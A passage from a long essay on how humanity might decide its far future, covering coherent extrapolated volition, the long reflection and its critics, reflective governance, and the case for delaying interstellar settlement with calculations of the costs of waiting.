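Muehlhauser and Williamson suggested replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they took from Bostrom. The AI would model many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade. This could settle disagreements without requiring amnesia. But no member could compare her own life with all the others, and if most of the paths led to madness, a randomly selected parliament would be mad. They admitted that it was less clear how a parliament would answer the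 objection about being better off dead.

Yudkowsky replied to that objection in a comment on their article. He argued that people judge their situation by comparison with what they are used to, and typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. This habit also makes their preferences circular, so the AI would have to remove it anyway to get consistent advice. He was also unconvinced that living a life is the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he did not want the AI to treat that as a reason to give him some.

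Muehlhauser and Williamson's more general defence was that CEV only has to estimate what is good for people well enough to choose a decent successor. Ideal advisor theories are meant to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so one absurd result can refute them. The LessWrong post *Against Utilitarianism* quotes a similar distinction, that most philosophers who idealise think the informed response makes something valuable and do not treat it as evidence of a separate fact.

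This defence works well for a moral realist, who can treat extrapolated people as unusually good witnesses to what is right. It is harder for Yudkowsky to use, because the Arbital article equates what is right, for a given speaker, with that speaker's extrapolated volition. If so, two equally good extrapolations that disagree are not just noisy measurements of the same thing, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

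### Would one person's extrapolations agree?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith presses this problem by imagining a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealised self read it, that self would regard the change as an insight, but her present self regards it as brainwashing. A moral realist can ask which self is closer to the truth. If there is no moral truth to appeal to, somebody has to decide whether the idealised self reads such novels, and in what order she reads everything else.

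The AI could leave that decision to the person herself, and Yudkowsky did want it to extrapolate people as they would wish. But she may be torn about how she wants to be improved, and consulting her improved self is circular, since the AI must first know what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky's answer was to proceed in stages. The AI asks what Fred would mean by "wiser" if he merely knew more and thought faster, then asks that wiser Fred the same question, keeping track of how far he has moved from the original. This avoids the circularity, but different routes may still lead to different results. The final Fred's approval of the route he took is little reassurance, because, as Carlsmith points out, a process that turned someone into a paperclip maximiser could leave him approving of that process too.

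A defender of CEV can accept that a person's idealised selves would disagree about a good deal. Hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can safely reject that goal even if his idealised selves differ about much else. Yudkowsky's rules allow for such disagreement, because the AI acts where it can predict what people would want and leaves options open elsewhere. But CEV may have least to offer on the questions that most need an answer. If one extrapolation of a person favours a vast population of digital minds and another favours a small and contented humanity, the AI can tell her to avoid extinction, which she probably knew already, but not which of the two futures to choose.

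### Would humanity's wishes cohere?

Yudkowsky expected some conflicts to shrink as people learned more, since many disputes rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that goodwill would combine across people more easily than hatred, because people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, want compatible things, while Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things. He offered no evidence that these effects would produce enough agreement, and accepted that the AI might report that humanity does not want anything in the required sense.

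If that happened, the programmers could try another reasonable definition of "want". Yudkowsky allowed about three attempts in total, because choosing among three outcomes already gives the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). The Arbital article adds that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

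Agreement could also be worse than disagreement if most people agreed on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which only 20% of people would become kind when extrapolated. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule wouldn't harm the voters themselves. He refused to write a bill of rights into the first version to prevent this. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong, and that fixing the result in advance would amount to taking over the world. He preferred to let a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and approve or reject it. The programmers could be able to shut the process down, but not to steer it.

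In Yudkowsky's later, more elaborate plan, the AI extrapolates everyone's volition, then separately extrapolates that of the people who contributed to the project. The extrapolated contributors can only accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI tries again with everyone, but leaves out whatever parts of people would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors then vote again, and a second rejection shuts the system down. This protects the victims in his example only if the contributors turn out to be kind, and it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has.

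Bargaining between extrapolated people has its own dangers. The Arbital article suggested that a parliament might protect minorities with strong views, so that a few vegans who cared intensely about animals could outweigh a majority who cared little. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning that he credited to Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version of the parliament, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if the members fail to agree. Suppose that 99% of members would create a heaven that the majority values at +1, while 1% sincerely want a hell that the majority values at −100. For the majority, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% can demand all the resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should use a random dictator as the starting point for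 bargaining. He also wrote that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Who counts as humanity?

The AI has to start with somebody's wishes, and Yudkowsky chose those of every living human, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. He left out other animals. If people would decide on reflection that chimpanzees deserve a say, their extrapolated selves can include chimpanzees in the next round. If the programmers mistakenly included all mammals from the start, that would be much harder to undo. Extrapolated animals might also have very strange preferences, and could outvote the humans.

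Yudkowsky gave similar answers for aliens and the dead. The living can include them later, and they are not here to withdraw their support if the project leaves them out. The second reason supports a political compromise, but it is a weak moral argument because it favours whoever can make trouble. And if the programmers can rely on extrapolated humans to look after chimpanzees, they could rely on their own extrapolated selves to look after everyone else. Yudkowsky saw this problem and appealed instead to fairness to the people who share the political process.

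A critic commenting on the Arbital article thought the choice was much more open. A rich person might want votes in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The critic added that equal votes are a strange way to avoid a fight, because they take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator who could obstruct the project. Great wealth may let everyone live well, but it can't satisfy everyone who has views about what happens to the whole universe.

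Digital minds make it even harder to choose whose volition to extrapolate. Giving each of them an equal vote would favour whoever made the most copies before the count, but if they had no vote, their welfare would depend on whether the extrapolated humans cared about them. Future people raise a similar problem, because the decision will partly determine which of them exist.

### Obeying a self that seems alien

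Carlsmith also asks what a fully informed version of himself would be like. To hold that much information, it might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines it showing him its ideal world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something he lacks the concepts to understand. It says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The alternative is a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which the galaxy-sized self tells him would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith does not think he has to believe this self just because it developed from his own mind.

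This case lacks much of what makes the diamond example appealing. Fred can see that he was wrong about box B once somebody opens it, without any change in what he wants, whereas Carlsmith could not see his mistake without becoming someone else. He concludes that idealised selves are best treated as advisers, whom people can trust to different degrees and stop trusting when they become too strange. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort, and Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self.

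Yudkowsky partly agrees. He wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. His rules also give distant selves much more power to forbid than to command. But the AI would act on the result whether or not he changed his opinions, and people who disagreed with a superintelligence might have no way to resist it.

The Last Judge is supposed to catch disasters, but some good outcomes would also look disastrous to it. Yudkowsky pointed out that many Americans in 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, so a judge from 1800 might have pressed the off switch. Without a judge, though, a programming error could end the world while everyone assumed the AI knew best.

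### Hypothetical people and real ones

CEV would avoid most of the waiting that other forms of deferral require. An AI could in principle finish the extrapolation before anyone launched a probe, so governments would not have to maintain a ban on space settlement for generations. The modelled people could also deliberate without having to win elections or race rivals to other stars.

However, none of the real people would have consented to the AI's changes. A prediction that a woman would agree after a thousand years of thought is different from her agreement, even if the prediction is correct. Yudkowsky accepted this for friends. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because humans extrapolate each other badly and enjoy interfering. He thought an AI called for different precautions. He also expected people to take over by voting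 directly once they were wise enough, so they would eventually give real consent, but only after the AI had made its first and perhaps largest changes.

Real successors might never reach the conclusions their idealised selves would. They could tire of the debate, fall for propaganda or sell their votes. But they could notice that a decision was hurting them and reverse it, whereas people living under a faulty extrapolation might have their complaints dismissed as ignorance.

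CEV does not entirely escape politics either. Whoever controls the AI has to extrapolate everyone's volition, even though extrapolating only their own would be easier and more to their taste, and then has to accept the result. The usual worry about deferral is that successors will be unwilling to act on good advice. Under CEV, only one group has to be willing, and only once, but that group would be giving up control of the world. And if Yudkowsky was right that humanity would ask only for first aid and time to grow up, the AI would leave the largest questions for real people to answer themselves.

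## The long reflection: settling what matters before acting

In the long reflection, people do the thinking themselves, in a safe period before anyone takes irreversible steps. Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI instead predicts what people would conclude after long thought.

MacAskill described the idea in two interviews in 2018. A year later, in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and her colleagues asked whether such a period would be warranted and how to go about it. Toby Ord gave the idea its best-known form in his book *The Precipice* (2020), which divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low, then reflect, and then achieve humanity's potential.

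The first phase is demanding because a very long reflection makes sense only if existential risk is very low. Ord calculated that if the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. At a constant 1% per century, the chance of getting through a 10,000-year reflection is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance, people would have to hold the risk to about one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million for a reflection of a million years. Both figures are far below Ord's estimate of one in six for the present century.

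### How long it would last, and what people could do meanwhile

Proposed lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to millions of years. According to *Long reflection*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, Ord suggested "centuries (or more)", Greaves and her colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, thousands or millions. In one 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another that year he said it might take a million years. Both interviews are quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020).

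These figures are mostly claims about how long it would be worth waiting for answers if necessary, not forecasts of how long finding them will take. MacAskill compared the decision to choosing a career, which deserves at least a few minutes' thought. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years is a hundred-thousandth of that, and the same fraction of an 80,000-hour career is 48 minutes. The comparison leaves out any resources lost while waiting.

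Ord expected ordinary life and most kinds of progress to continue during the long reflection. He mentioned the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields ran for centuries alongside everything else. People could still cure malaria, for example, before they had finished the philosophy. But before each bold step that might lock in much of the future, they would need to be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what they were aiming at. Ord's examples of such steps include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt radically new biological forms.

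Ord's guiding principle was to minimise lock-in, but a permanent commitment to avoid extinction is itself a kind of lock-in. He preferred commitments that, like most constitutions, are very hard but not impossible to overturn. He would even leave humanity the option of ending itself, after a delay or by a large supermajority, in case people eventually concluded that this was best.

MacAskill described the society he has in mind more specifically in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He called for more cultural and intellectual diversity. He also wanted fairly free migration, since where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better. He wanted to discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and suggested that international law might have to stop any single country from becoming too populous, so that no culture could conquer the rest.

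In 2018 MacAskill also considered what would happen if people had obedient AIs running the economy and told them to figure out what is right and do it. He called this "quite a reckless thing to do", although he is sympathetic to moral realism. He wanted the AIs to supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements. People might then hand over more of the judgements gradually, over a very long time.

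MacAskill hoped the reflection would produce a goal that people with very different values could support. Failing that, they could compromise by devoting part of the universe to art and flourishing and another part to pure bliss. He also considered dividing the universe at the start, which would give each of ten billion people about a thousand galaxies to keep or trade. He thought this would turn out fairly well, but worried that if there is a correct moral view, many owners would miss it.

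### Getting safe without choosing the future

The blogger Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), objected that humanity can't finish the first phase without making many of the choices reserved for the second. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, for instance, might require a world government, or one dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the kind of question the long reflection is meant to settle. MacAskill also imagined that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether humans should alter themselves is another such question. Stocker feared that people who reached the long reflection would regret what they had done to get there.

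Ord thought a single world state might increase existential risk by making global totalitarianism possible. He guessed that humanity would do better with the bare minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A treaty that lets inspectors into laboratories is easier to undo than a world army. But nobody has worked out in detail what the minimum is, and if it turns out to include worldwide surveillance, minimal rules won't be much more reassuring than a world state.

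Dai has argued that the order should be closer to the reverse. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he lists human flaws that he thinks more time and cleverer assistants won't easily fix. In his view, people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without noticing it, flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead them, and much of their morality is in practice a competition for status. In a discussion with Ord below the essay, Dai said that humanity could become secure only once it had largely corrected these flaws, because until then it might drift into bad values and stay there, or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence.

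These objections apply to a long reflection of any length, since even a short one has to begin with somebody in charge of dangerous technology. They are strongest against the idea of two separate phases, with safety first and reflection second. Ord wrote that some ethical questions might be too urgent to leave until humanity was safe, and that people should look for them while they work on safety. This changes the advice from postponing every irreversible choice to making the unavoidable ones early and in the form that is easiest to undo.

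### Small changes and the authority to stop them

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021, and his criticism focused on what would happen once it had begun. He argued that most irreversible changes come from many people making small choices that push in the same direction, rather than from a single bold decision. Within a few decades, the results are so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive. The world's cities came to be built around the car in this way, for example. To prevent this kind of change for centuries, he argued, an authority would have to interfere far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

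Hanson also doubted that the period would end. Generations who grew up in an unchanging world of debate might come to think of it as ideal. If ending it took a strong consensus, any small group could prolong the reflection forever. Governments could instead let the restrictions lapse unless renewed, but then a small group that wanted to launch early would only have to block the renewal.

Hanson's argument about small changes is decisive against a plan to prevent everything that would be hard to reverse. Defenders can reply that they mean only changes that are irreversible in principle. That standard is unclear, since with enough money and cooperation people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. A short list of specific acts would be clearer. Interstellar launches would belong on it, and an authority that polices launch sites would not need to regulate how people build their cities.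 MacAskill's limit on national populations, by contrast, would require the kind of intrusive authority that Hanson had in mind. The drawback of a short list is that values would keep drifting while people reflected.

Even an agreement that forbids only a few acts has to hold up against people who want to break it. Stocker pointed out that whoever explores the galaxy first might gain so much that waiting would be irrational for them. The more likely it is that somebody will break the agreement, the less the others gain by keeping it. He concluded that everybody would know the reflection had no chance of being completed. This goes too far, because the temptation depends on whether a cheat expects to get away with it and keep what it reaches. But a breach becomes much more likely the longer the reflection lasts. Suppose ten powers can launch, and each has a 1% chance per century of doing so.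 The chance that all of them hold back is about 99% over ten years, but about one in 23,000 over 10,000 years.

The long reflection may also be unfair to the people who live through it. Stocker counts 500 generations in 10,000 years, most of which would give something up for people more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be caryatids, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". The sacrifice is smaller if most progress continues, as Ord intended, but it could still be severe for some people. A treatment that stops ageing, for example, might change society irreversibly and so have to wait until the reflection ends. But it is hard to imagine a government funding research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120.

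### Whether standing still would damage reasoning

The long reflection might also make people worse at reflecting. Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, argued in 2022 that competition and physical constraints discourage false beliefs. A tribe that deceives itself about hunting goes hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. Academics depend much more on their colleagues' approval, which Larks thinks has made universities more vulnerable than businesses to ideas that spread for reasons other than truth. If humanity ended war, growth and expansion all at once, ideas might spread mainly because they were fun to believe or because their followers punished doubters. If the economy stopped growing, people could become richer only at others' expense, so they would have a motive to invent moral arguments for deserving more.

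Migration would be a weak check on this. A society may be pleasant to live in because it extorts money from its neighbours, or because its residents have no children and rely on immigrants from countries where people do. Larks also noticed that two of MacAskill's suggestions, migration and a limit on population, conflict. The United States and its close allies may already be powerful enough to conquer everyone else. If so, the limit would close the most popular destinations, and migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

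Larks acknowledged that neither Ord nor MacAskill clearly proposed to stop growth, and presented the argument as a warning about how later generations might carry out the plan. The warning is easy to heed if the reflection lasts a few decades, but over 10,000 years growth would largely stop whatever the policy. An economy that grew by 2% a year for that long would end up about 10⁸⁶ times its original size, which the resources of the solar system could not support. Settling space would not sustain that rate either, because even settlers travelling at the speed of light would gain territory far too slowly. Larks's preferred alternative, to reflect while expanding between galaxies, would therefore postpone the end of growth without avoiding it.

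Gloor raised a subtler effect in reply to Larks. Many people become committed altruists because the world seems to be in a desperate state. In a long reflection, the worst problems would be under control, so people might form quite different moral identities. He did not say whether that would be good or bad, but it means that living in a calm world could itself affect people's judgments about what matters.

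A more general worry is that long chains of thought go wrong without evidence. If each step of a 20-step argument has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is about 36%. One reader of a recent defence of the long reflection concluded from this kind of reasoning that humanity should reflect while it expands, and learn from experience.

Experience is useful, but people can get a good deal of it without leaving the solar system. A town could try an unusual way of living, for example, and report the results. A commenter on Dai's essay suggested that humanity should take small steps, see what happens and deliberate again. The same commenter illustrated the danger of a bolder experiment with someone who is sure that she values happiness and sends out self-replicating probes to convert the universe into matter that has only pleasant experiences. This isn't what she really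 wanted, but she can't find that out because the probes have converted her too.

### Whether people would agree in the end

Stocker doubted that 10,000 years of philosophy would settle much. MacAskill's case relies partly on Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery. If living in a slave society explains that mistake, philosophers' circumstances may explain their insights too. Thucydides, for example, wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to be a possession for all time, but he could not have written it without living through the war.

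Philosophers in a long reflection would also be influenced by their circumstances. Stocker imagined that humanity reaches safety only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs. The philosophers of that society would have a strong motive to avoid concluding that those minds had mattered, much as Aristotle had a motive to defend slavery.

His other argument comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some genuine values can't be combined. No city could have had all of Athens's broad political participation and personal liberty along with all of Sparta's discipline and common service. If good ways of life exclude one another, more thought will not reveal a single best one.

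Adelstein defends reflection on more modest grounds in *For A Deep Reflection* (2026). If people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and today they might take factory farming. He thinks it would be suspicious to conclude that this is the first generation without a serious moral blind spot. The argument doesn't require moral realism, he adds, because someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still plan a beautiful universe more or less carefully.

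He also shows how much can depend on a dispute in philosophy. According to totalism, a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, each person contributes their welfare minus some threshold, so anyone below the threshold lowers the total. Suppose the threshold is 10 and settlers create a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 1. This is a gain of 1 trillion under totalism but a loss of 9 trillion under the critical-level view.

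This example supports careful thought before acting, but it also illustrates Stocker's worry, because clever people have argued about population ethics for decades without agreeing. Berlin's pluralism is a serious problem for anyone who expects civilisation to have a single purpose, but less so for MacAskill's compromise, in which different groups pursue different goods in different places. A totalist and a critical-level theorist might still object to what the other does with a distant galaxy, but they could probably agree not to fill either galaxy with factory farms, just as people can recognise that slavery is a mistake without agreeing on an ideal.

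Ord now seems to expect reflection to work in this untidy way. Replying to Dai, he described it as a continuation of the "very messy process" by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years. He thought people could do better than leave the process entirely alone, but was wary of formalising it in case they got stuck. Dai was surprised by how much they agreed, and his own hope rests on the same historical progress, which he finds mysterious. This is a difficulty for both of them, because people who don't know why moral progress happened can't be sure which conditions to preserve.

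### Reflection at machine speed

Most early discussion assumed that people would do the thinking at human speed. Adelstein expects AI to be able to do more in a few years than people could in a thousand, and calls the result a "Deep Reflection". He reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and that freezing progress for 1,000 years would be untenable. Will Aldred, who compiled the *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), knew of unpublished discussions in which people seriously considered a reflection lasting only weeks, with many very fast AIs doing most of the work.

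Stocker had considered an even shorter reflection. He cited an estimate from the literature on simulated worlds that all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental computations in total, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. Such a machine could repeat the whole history of human thought in a millionth of a second. But people would first have to build it, and he thought they could make disastrous or irreversible choices before it was finished. He also doubted that computing power could solve the problems of moral philosophy.

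A reflection of only a few years avoids most of Hanson's and Larks's criticisms. Small changes have little time to add up, nobody grows up thinking that stagnation is normal, and rivals have to trust each other for a much shorter time. Stocker's question about what people must decide beforehand remains just as important. A short reflection also depends much more on the quality of the AI's philosophy, and people who ask an AI to solve ethics may have no good way to check its answer.

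People may also be unable to keep up. In November 2026 Forethought published an article by Stefan Torges on how long the long reflection would be, under the line "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." A person can read an excellent argument about parenthood in an afternoon, but parents come to value some things only after years of living with a child. If AIs produced 10,000 years' worth of moral philosophy by next spring, voters could accept the conclusions on trust or take the time to make up their own minds. MacAskill's original plan, in which people make the judgements, requires them to take that time. For a decision as large as the fate of the galaxy, that might mean decades, which is much longer than a few weeks but far shorter than a million years.

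AI also casts doubt on whether a reflection of millennia could ever have happened. To be safe for that long, humanity needs either superintelligence that it can trust or a ban on superintelligence that never fails. Trustworthy superintelligence could presumably help it make rapid progress in moral philosophy too, so there would be little reason to take millennia. Under a permanent ban, humanity would have to stop every laboratory and government from building superintelligence for longer than any state has ever existed. MacAskill and Ord described a world that is secure for ages but still ignorant of what matters, which is possible only in a narrow range of conditions between these two cases. Dai asked Ord whether he had meant the long reflection to come before or after superintelligence.

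A society could become secure without becoming morally wise, as a competent police state might. An obedient superintelligence could also protect people from every physical danger without telling them what to value, either because they preferred to work that out themselves or because nobody had made it good at ethics. There are also less ambitious plans for gaining time. In one, outlined by Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI safety, developers first build AIs that are more capable than people and trustworthy enough to advise on what to do next. He allowed five to ten years for this, during which the US government would stop anyone from building something vastly more intelligent. Critics doubt this would be enough, because the developers would be unable to check the AIs' philosophy and would be waiting for someone else to do something reckless.

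### Aiming for good reflective governance

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2024 that humanity should aim for "good reflective governance" instead of a separate period of reflection. He compared the future to a system with basins of attraction, which are states the system rarely leaves once it enters them. Extinction is one such state, and he thought wise collective decision-making might be another, because people who decide well would want their successors to be able to decide at least as well. Reflection could then continue indefinitely, with new and perhaps local questions arising as people spread through space.

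Cotton-Barratt did not think anyone should try to reach this state straight away. In his terms, people can prepare for specific events within a planning horizon, usually less than twenty years off, and can predict hardly anything beyond a foresight horizon. He guessed that the foresight horizon was at most about a thousand years away, and perhaps much closer. Good reflective governance probably lies somewhere between the two. Since nobody knows exactly what it requires, he recommended encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity rather than committing to a constitution now.

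Cotton-Barratt was more worried about leaving out an essential ingredient than about including too many, since a good process could discard what it did not need. But he allowed that some ingredients might be "cancerous" and corrupt the process from within. Some bad basins also resemble the good one. A thoughtful dictatorship might reflect carefully, protect its way of reflecting and still miss what is valuable. This exposes an obvious weakness in the idea, because he identifies good governance largely by where it eventually leads, and people in the wrong basin would be just as satisfied with their progress.

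In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* (2024) he concluded that developers should give priority to AI that negotiates on people's behalf, helps them act wisely and make progress in philosophy, or is truthful enough for rivals to rely on as a witness. An AI witness might confirm that a country was keeping to an agreement without revealing the country's other secrets. Personal assistants that explain complicated subjects would be useful too, but he expected companies to build those anyway.

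Cotton-Barratt also wanted humans to give up control slowly, if they give it up at all. He thought it would be safer to make many people wiser and better at cooperating than to put one intelligence in charge at the start. They might still choose to hand control to a single system later, but by then they would already be deciding well. If all eight billion people could not agree, he preferred a solution that 100,000 people had worked out together to one that only 100 had.

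Hanson's complaint about a static world has little force against this proposal, which doesn't require one, and Larks's demand for contact with reality is easy to meet. The problem of power is harder, because whoever is ahead in AI has to let people govern themselves reflectively, and rivals have to believe that it will. Aldred found no work on precisely how a country that expected to develop superintelligence first could credibly promise to share power afterwards. He mentioned that the leading company could build the promise into its AI and let others inspect it, though he thought the engineering would probably be difficult. The promise would have to be made before superintelligence is developed, while rivals could still respond to a refusal.

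## Delaying space settlement and other irreversible steps

A ban on interstellar launches would restrict people much less than a long reflection, because they could carry on with nearly everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggested an international agreement not to send settling probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while or without widespread approval. People could use the time to work out, with superintelligent help, how to govern settlement before it began. Companies could still mine asteroids or build on Mars, subject to any other government rules.

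The proposed delay has no fixed length. A mission could go ahead once it had a high degree of international consensus. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought diplomats might accept such a clause in a new space treaty without much argument, partly because few people in space law are thinking about other stars.

### Why a launch might be impossible to undo

The case for a ban depends on settlement needing few enough resources for one country or company to begin alone. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach, using only technology that known physics allows. They imagined machines taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use the power to mine the planet, and turn the material into more collectors. Because each batch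 would speed up the next, dismantling Mercury would take about 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

The collectors would then power launchers. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. A machine that light may be enough, since an acorn weighing one gram can grow into an oak. Armstrong and Sandberg also considered a 500-ton machine based on a cautious design from 1980. The last two columns show how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launches.

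| How the probe slows down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Time with 30-gram machines | Time with 500-ton machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket; cosmic expansion slows it | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

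Even a large error in the energy estimates would change little. If the fusion design needed a thousand times more energy, the launches would take 250 days instead of six hours. The weight of the machine matters far more. Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram device that still works after millions of years in space. If the real one weighs 500 tons, the launches needed to settle the universe would take centuries, and rivals would have time to notice and join.

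A first mover may also be hard to catch. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nothing travels faster than light, so a country could begin settling space before others were able to intercept its probes. This argument is most convincing for nearby stars. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed reaches a star ten light years away 37 days after a beam of light would, so a rival that leaves two months later cannot get there first. A head start matters much less over longer distances. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and a rival whose probes travel at 99.9% of light speed could leave almost 23,000 years later and still arrive first, though each kilogram of probe would need about 3.5 times as much energy.

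It is less certain that the first arrivals could keep what they reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems probably favour the defender. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and would have little reason to, since trade and communication between stars are so slow. Defenders could also surround their system with dust. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a particle of about a billionth of a gram could destroy an unshielded probe travelling at 99% of light speed. But an invading force might slow down before it reached the cloud, which would make the dust less dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they know of no standard treatment of the question, and that the usual assumption in popular fiction is that whoever strikes first wins. If that assumption is right, the first division of the stars would be less permanent, but people would still have other reasons to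 avoid an unplanned race.

### The price of waiting

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would forgo about 10¹⁴ lives. If people ran as software on computers powered by those stars, the figure would be about 10²⁹.

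Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of what they could support, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum wiki's entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined that phrase for the loss caused by delay, but later writers have often used it for the loss from never settling space or settling it badly.

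Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything sent from Earth to catch them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that a signal sent today at the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. He called the region inside this limit the affectable universe and estimated that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

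The radius of this region shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume lost each year is three times 1 in 16.5 billion, or 1 in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, the figure he gave earlier in *The precipice*. That is about three galaxies a year. After a billion years, about 20% of the galaxies would be out of reach, and after 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would still be within reach.

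At Ord's rate, waiting 10,000 years loses about 2 millionths of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a million years loses about 2 in 10,000. Suppose that people launching now would have a 50% chance of choosing a good way to settle space, that a bad choice would be worth nothing, and that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much. Then waiting 10,000 years is better than launching now if it raises the chance of choosing well from 50% to more than about 50.0001%. Waiting a million years is better if it raises the chance to more than about 50.01%.

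The other physical losses from waiting are similarly small. A star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years, so each year of waiting uses up one part in ten billion of its fuel, half the yearly loss Ord estimates. Waiting could also increase the number of galaxies people eventually reach. In Armstrong and Sandberg's table, probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light can reach 36 times as many galaxies as probes travelling at 50%, so a civilisation that had only fission rockets would reach far more galaxies by taking a million years to develop something faster. Ord's figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. He says this isn't settled and that the limits would need a new analysis if it turned out to be false.

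Astronomy gives people almost no reason to hurry, but the calculation doesn't show that waiting would improve the choice. Whether they should wait depends on who will be choosing afterwards and how well they will choose. If 10,000 years of deliberation raised the chance of choosing well to 51%, the benefit would be about ten thousand times the value of the lost galaxies. But if one company took over the Solar System in the meantime and the chance fell to 49%, the harm would be about as large.

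### Danger during the wait

If humanity might destroy itself while it waits, the galaxies that move out of reach are also a small part of the expected loss. Ord notes that a civilisation spread over many stars and galaxies would be much harder to wipe out. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in 10,000 per century, which is very low by present standards, and that settlement would remove it. Each year of waiting would then lose one millionth of the future's expected value, 5,000 times the loss from retreating galaxies. To make up for this, a wait of 10,000 years would have to raise the chance of choosing well from 50% to about 50.5%.

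If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, humanity would probably not survive a wait of 10,000 years, so even perfect deliberation could not justify one. A ten-year wait would be easy to justify because it carries an extinction risk of only about 0.1%. It would only need to raise the chance of choosing well from 50% to 50.05%.

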